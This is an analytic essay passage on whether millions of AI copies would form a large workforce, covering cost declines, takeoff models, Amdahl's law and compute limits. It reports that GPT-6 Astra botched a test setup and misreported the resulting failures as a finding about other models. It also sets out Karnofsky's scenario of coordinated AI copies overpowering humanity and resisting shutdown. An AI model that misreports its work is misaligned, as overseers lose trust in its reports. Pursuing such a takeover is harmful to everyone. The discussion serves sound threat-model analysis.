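The usual reply to Ord is that high running costs don't last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), which responds to a later essay by Ord, estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls 5 to 10 times a year. For instance, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell by about two thirds.

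Several things reduce the hardware each worker needs. Chips improve, engineers find ways to shrink the cache, and models learn to reason more concisely. Developers also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate the output of a large or slow one. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Google DeepMind built in 2017. It chose moves using a search that ran its network thousands of times, and its developers repeatedly trained the network to predict the search's results. The network eventually played at roughly professional level without search, but it was still far stronger with search, so training had captured only part of the benefit of the extra computation.

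Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report Epoch AI's most careful measurement, which tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

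Falling costs do not make the newest model cheap on its first day, because the fall is measured from the cost when a model first reaches a given score. Earlier savings on chips and software carry over to the new system, but developers have tended to use them to add ability. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that prices for a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and that much of the progress on benchmarks had come from using more expensive models. The average price customers pay is not much of a guide either, because it also depends on which models they use. According to Fortune (2026), American businesses paid 41% less per million tokens in September 2026 than at the peak in March, but the share of their usage going to the most advanced models had also dropped, from 53% to 45% in about a month.

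Falling prices limit how long human-level AI could cost more than a human worker. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 66% a quarter, and half as fast two years later. If the first human-level AI cost ten times as much as a person, its cost would fall to a person's wage in about six months at the initial rate, or eleven months at the average rate. If it cost 100 times as much, that would take between one and two years.

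Those times may be too short. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early price drop comes from shrinking profit margins, which doesn't let a chip run more copies. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI also warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle than you'd expect from their benchmark scores, which would matter more in a job than in an exam.

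Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline in the prices AI companies post for 3,208 models. Quality-adjusted prices per token roughly halved in a year, though excluding benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changes this estimate considerably. The price buyers pay per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models used more and more tokens. If the cost of human-level AI only halved each year, a system that initially cost ten times a person's wage would take more than three years to match that wage.

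## Whether many copies amount to a large workforce

Ten million human-level copies are equivalent to ten million workers only if their work adds up as people's work does, which is premise 4. In some ways it should add up better. People spend two decades in education and then months learning how a particular employer works. A new copy starts with all the model's knowledge, and its operator can give it the same background material another copy is already using. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds that copies can share code and experiment logs directly, and presumably won't leave to start a competitor. Copies also don't sleep or get bored. An operator can also run fewer copies at a higher speed, which reduces total output somewhat but helps when each step of a job has to wait for the one before.

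### AI workers in Davidson's takeoff model

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to doing all of it. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures it as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year.

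Davidson measures progress in effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the quality of the algorithms. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips supply twice the effective compute. His best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task takes 10,000 times more effective compute to train than AI able to do 20% of them. The evidence is thin, and he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more jumps of that size might be enough, which would be roughly a 100,000-fold increase. Comparisons of brain size and IQ suggest only a hundredfold increase.

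At each time step, the simulation calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and, from that, the share of tasks AI can do. It then adds the AI workers' labour to research on chips and software, and the resulting improvements make the next training run larger. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, automation shortens takeoff from about 12 years to 5. When he varies the inputs across the ranges he finds plausible, the median takeoff is about 3 years, and 80% of the results fall between 10 months and 12.5 years.

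Until AI can do every task, extra copies help only up to a point. If AI takes over a share *x* of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by 1/(1 − *x*). More copies raise output further, but the tasks that still need people limit the total increase to a factor of 1/(1 − *x*)³, by Davidson's best guess. With half of all tasks automated, output would at least double but, on that guess, could rise no more than eightfold, however many copies were running. Even when AI can do every cognitive task, the copies still need equipment. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited human-level AI with no additional equipment would multiply world output by about 6 and the pace of chip research by about 100.

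Software research needs less equipment. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Daniel Eth, considers what happens once AI can do all of it. Perhaps hundreds of thousands of people now do such research, most of them on less advanced systems. Eth and Davidson expect the automated workforce to match millions of top researchers. But until running costs fall, they caution, the first such AI might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. They estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, and that full automation might shorten this to a month or two.

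Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In a toy model, one AI writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the number of AIs that the same chips can run. If the next two doublings need 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If they need only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. Data on image-recognition software point to acceleration, though the range of uncertainty includes a slowdown. But the toy model assumes premise 4, because in it two AIs always write twice as many useful papers as one.

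### Missing skills

Today's models can't fill most jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) tested six models in November on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's general ranking, met the standard expected of an employee.

In an earlier round in October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at anything requiring judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned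 no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

The gap is closing fast, though. Epoch AI dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as architecture and animation, and human judges compare the results with a professional's. At launch, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) writes that the newer Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and that its gaps have become harder to describe.

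The running-copies argument is conditional on human-level AI, so these results affect when it applies but not its logic. They suggest that a developer can't get the workforce early by running more copies of a weaker model, because every copy would lack the same skills. Davidson's limit shows how much a few missing skills can hold back the rest.

### Copies that think alike

A more lasting worry is that a million copies might have much the same ideas. This matters for research because, as Trammell points out, a second paper describing the same algorithm is worth almost nothing. It hardly matters for ordinary production, where a firm that doubles its staff and machines can do the same thing twice and sell twice as much.

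Critics of the idea that AI research could accelerate itself say that human researchers bring different training and ideas, while copies of an AI are identical. Asking ChatGPT for research ideas five times doesn't make the final ideas five times as good. Defenders reply with a thought experiment in which a leading lab can either duplicate Ava, a talented researcher, or hire more people. Her duplicates would arrive with no new ideas, but they could retrain and specialise, as engineers already do. New hires come from a limited pool, and the more people the lab hires, the further below Ava's level it has to go. The critics accept that the work done by a small group of Avas would grow almost in proportion to their number. They think a company staffed entirely by Avas would be highly prone to groupthink, with her blind spots affecting everything it did.

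Trammell partly agrees with the critics. He argues that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, their biases would be highly correlated, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects this to change, because developers can alter a neural network far more easily than a brain. With enough further training, teams of AIs could eventually become more diverse than human teams. Until then, the similarity between copies should reduce the value of extra copies most in research, and least in work such as handling separate customers' accounts, where it doesn't matter if two copies use the same method.

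### Work that has to happen in order

Some jobs take time no matter how many people work on them. In his summary of the takeoff research, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson quotes the old saying that "nine mothers can't make a baby in one month". Computer scientists express the point as Amdahl's law. If *n* workers can share a fraction *p* of a job, and the rest has to happen in sequence, they can finish it faster than one worker by a factor of at most

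$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}$$

If 90% of a job can be divided among copies, a million copies finish it less than ten times as fast as one, because the other 10% has to be done in sequence. Running each copy faster can shorten the sequential part too, if that part consists of thinking rather than waiting for something else.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes a direct test of Amdahl's law. The researchers varied the number of AI agents and how much the subtasks depended on one another, and they assigned the subtasks in advance so that the agents had little to coordinate. The gains stayed within the upper bound that Amdahl's law predicts. Teams gained most on highly divisible tasks and almost nothing on sequential ones.

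When agents also have to coordinate, a team can do worse than a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the other three, they reported to a coordinator, debated with each other, or did both. The table compares the worst and best kinds of team on each task with a single agent.

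| Task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks with many software tools | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

In financial analysis, several agents could investigate different sources at once, while a single agent had to work through them one at a time. But making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, laid out the materials and made the object. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did anything useful. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

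Kim and colleagues gave every team the same total budget as the single agent, so each member had less to work with. A developer with millions of copies would be adding effort rather than dividing a fixed amount, so the losses in the table don't mean that an extra copy would reduce the developer's output. They do show that coordination takes a lot of computation. For teams that communicated, the extra computation was roughly three to five times a single agent's total, and the Minecraft teams used much of theirs on messages about unnecessary steps.

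How much a team helps also depends on the model. In *WybeCoder* (2026), a study of AI systems that write programs and prove them correct, splitting the work among agents clearly helped Gemini 3, but GPT-5 and two Claude models did better with a single sequence of attempts. *SquidAgent* (2026) notes that existing teams are often slower than their designers expect, and sometimes slower than one agent. These teams are small and their models fall short of human level, so the results are weak evidence about a workforce of millions.

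Better tools, which Trammell calls "parallelization technology", can make more of a job divisible. His example is a team of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join, they can't double it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. In Trammell's model, the pace of research depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the technology for using it in parallel. In the standard economic models, by contrast, some effort may be duplicated, but enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast.

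He sets out three cases for what follows once AI can do all research:

1. Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort. The standard models then hold, including any explosion in progress they predict.
2. It improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general. Progress still explodes, but more slowly.
3. It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may then raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

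Trammell still thinks an explosion is likely. He expects a large one-time gain from switching from people to AI, because copies are much easier to brief and coordinate, but he expects there would still be a limit on the useful number of agents. Raising that limit is itself a research problem, and hardly anyone has studied how fast it could rise. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much the tools raise the limit.

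### Too few chips for experiments

AI research also needs computing power for experiments, and running more copies doesn't supply it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, states this objection with a formula that economists use for production:

$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is computing power for experiments and *L* is research labour, all equal to 1 today. The weight α is one half. The parameter ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. If it is negative, a fixed amount of computing power puts a ceiling on progress. As labour grows without limit, *L* to the power ρ shrinks to zero, and with *K* still at 1 the formula becomes

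$$Y_{\max} = 0.5^{1/\rho}, \qquad \text{so for } \rho = -0.2, \quad Y_{\max} = 0.5^{-5} = 32$$

An unlimited number of researchers, however clever, could then make software progress only about 30 times as fast as today. Economists' estimates of ρ, mostly for other industries, run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling anywhere from 2 to 100. Epoch AI raised the objection using a figure of −0.4 from American manufacturing, for which the ceiling is about 6. The formula also gives the speed-up for any particular increase in labour:

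| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

Davidson replies that ρ is probably closer to zero for AI research. The economic estimates typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, far too little to predict the effect of a millionfold increase. They also measure the effect of adding workers to a firm, whereas copies may become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Finally, research depends more on experiments than on chips themselves, and when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.

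A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter. Davidson points out that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer of these over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithms have kept improving. Figures on spending by four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 are inconclusive. They suggest that labour can easily replace the scarce input if that input is computing power in general, but can hardly replace it at all if it is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models.

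Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, so a shortage of chips would matter little at first and a great deal later. He gives a 10–40% chance of a software explosion, an increase of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute within a year without new hardware. Even a 30-fold speedup would fit a year of progress at today's pace into 12 days, though progress would slow as ideas became harder to find. The objection about scarce chips applies only to research that needs large experiments. Copies doing legal or office work would need very few chips beyond those they run on.

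### From labour to power

A large workforce normally gives power to whoever directs it. Karnofsky's conclusion that AI could defeat humanity rests on a further assumption, stated openly in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, that the copies share an aim opposed to people's and act on it together. Copies of one model, like Shulman's brain emulations, would probably start with much the same motives, which could make them more dangerous. But they would also have to coordinate on a scale far beyond any of the agent teams in these experiments, and different instructions could lead them to pursue different aims.

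Karnofsky responds to the objection that AIs have no bodies by saying that people would worry if a huge, skilled population on another planet were trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Such a population could earn money and act through people and machines. He accepts that humans could hinder hostile AIs by switching off servers, but doubts that this would be enough to stop them. He also expects some warning signs, but says that revolutions have them too, and that people can still go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning together.

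Another objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single system could overpower the rest. Karnofsky replies that this won't protect people if the AIs side with each other against them, because the outcome would then depend on the AIs' total number and resources compared with humanity's. This is the weakest of his replies, because it assumes that the AIs would cooperate, which is the point in dispute. If rival developers' systems have different aims, or most copies do what their operators ask, a larger population of AIs also means more of them available to stop an attack.
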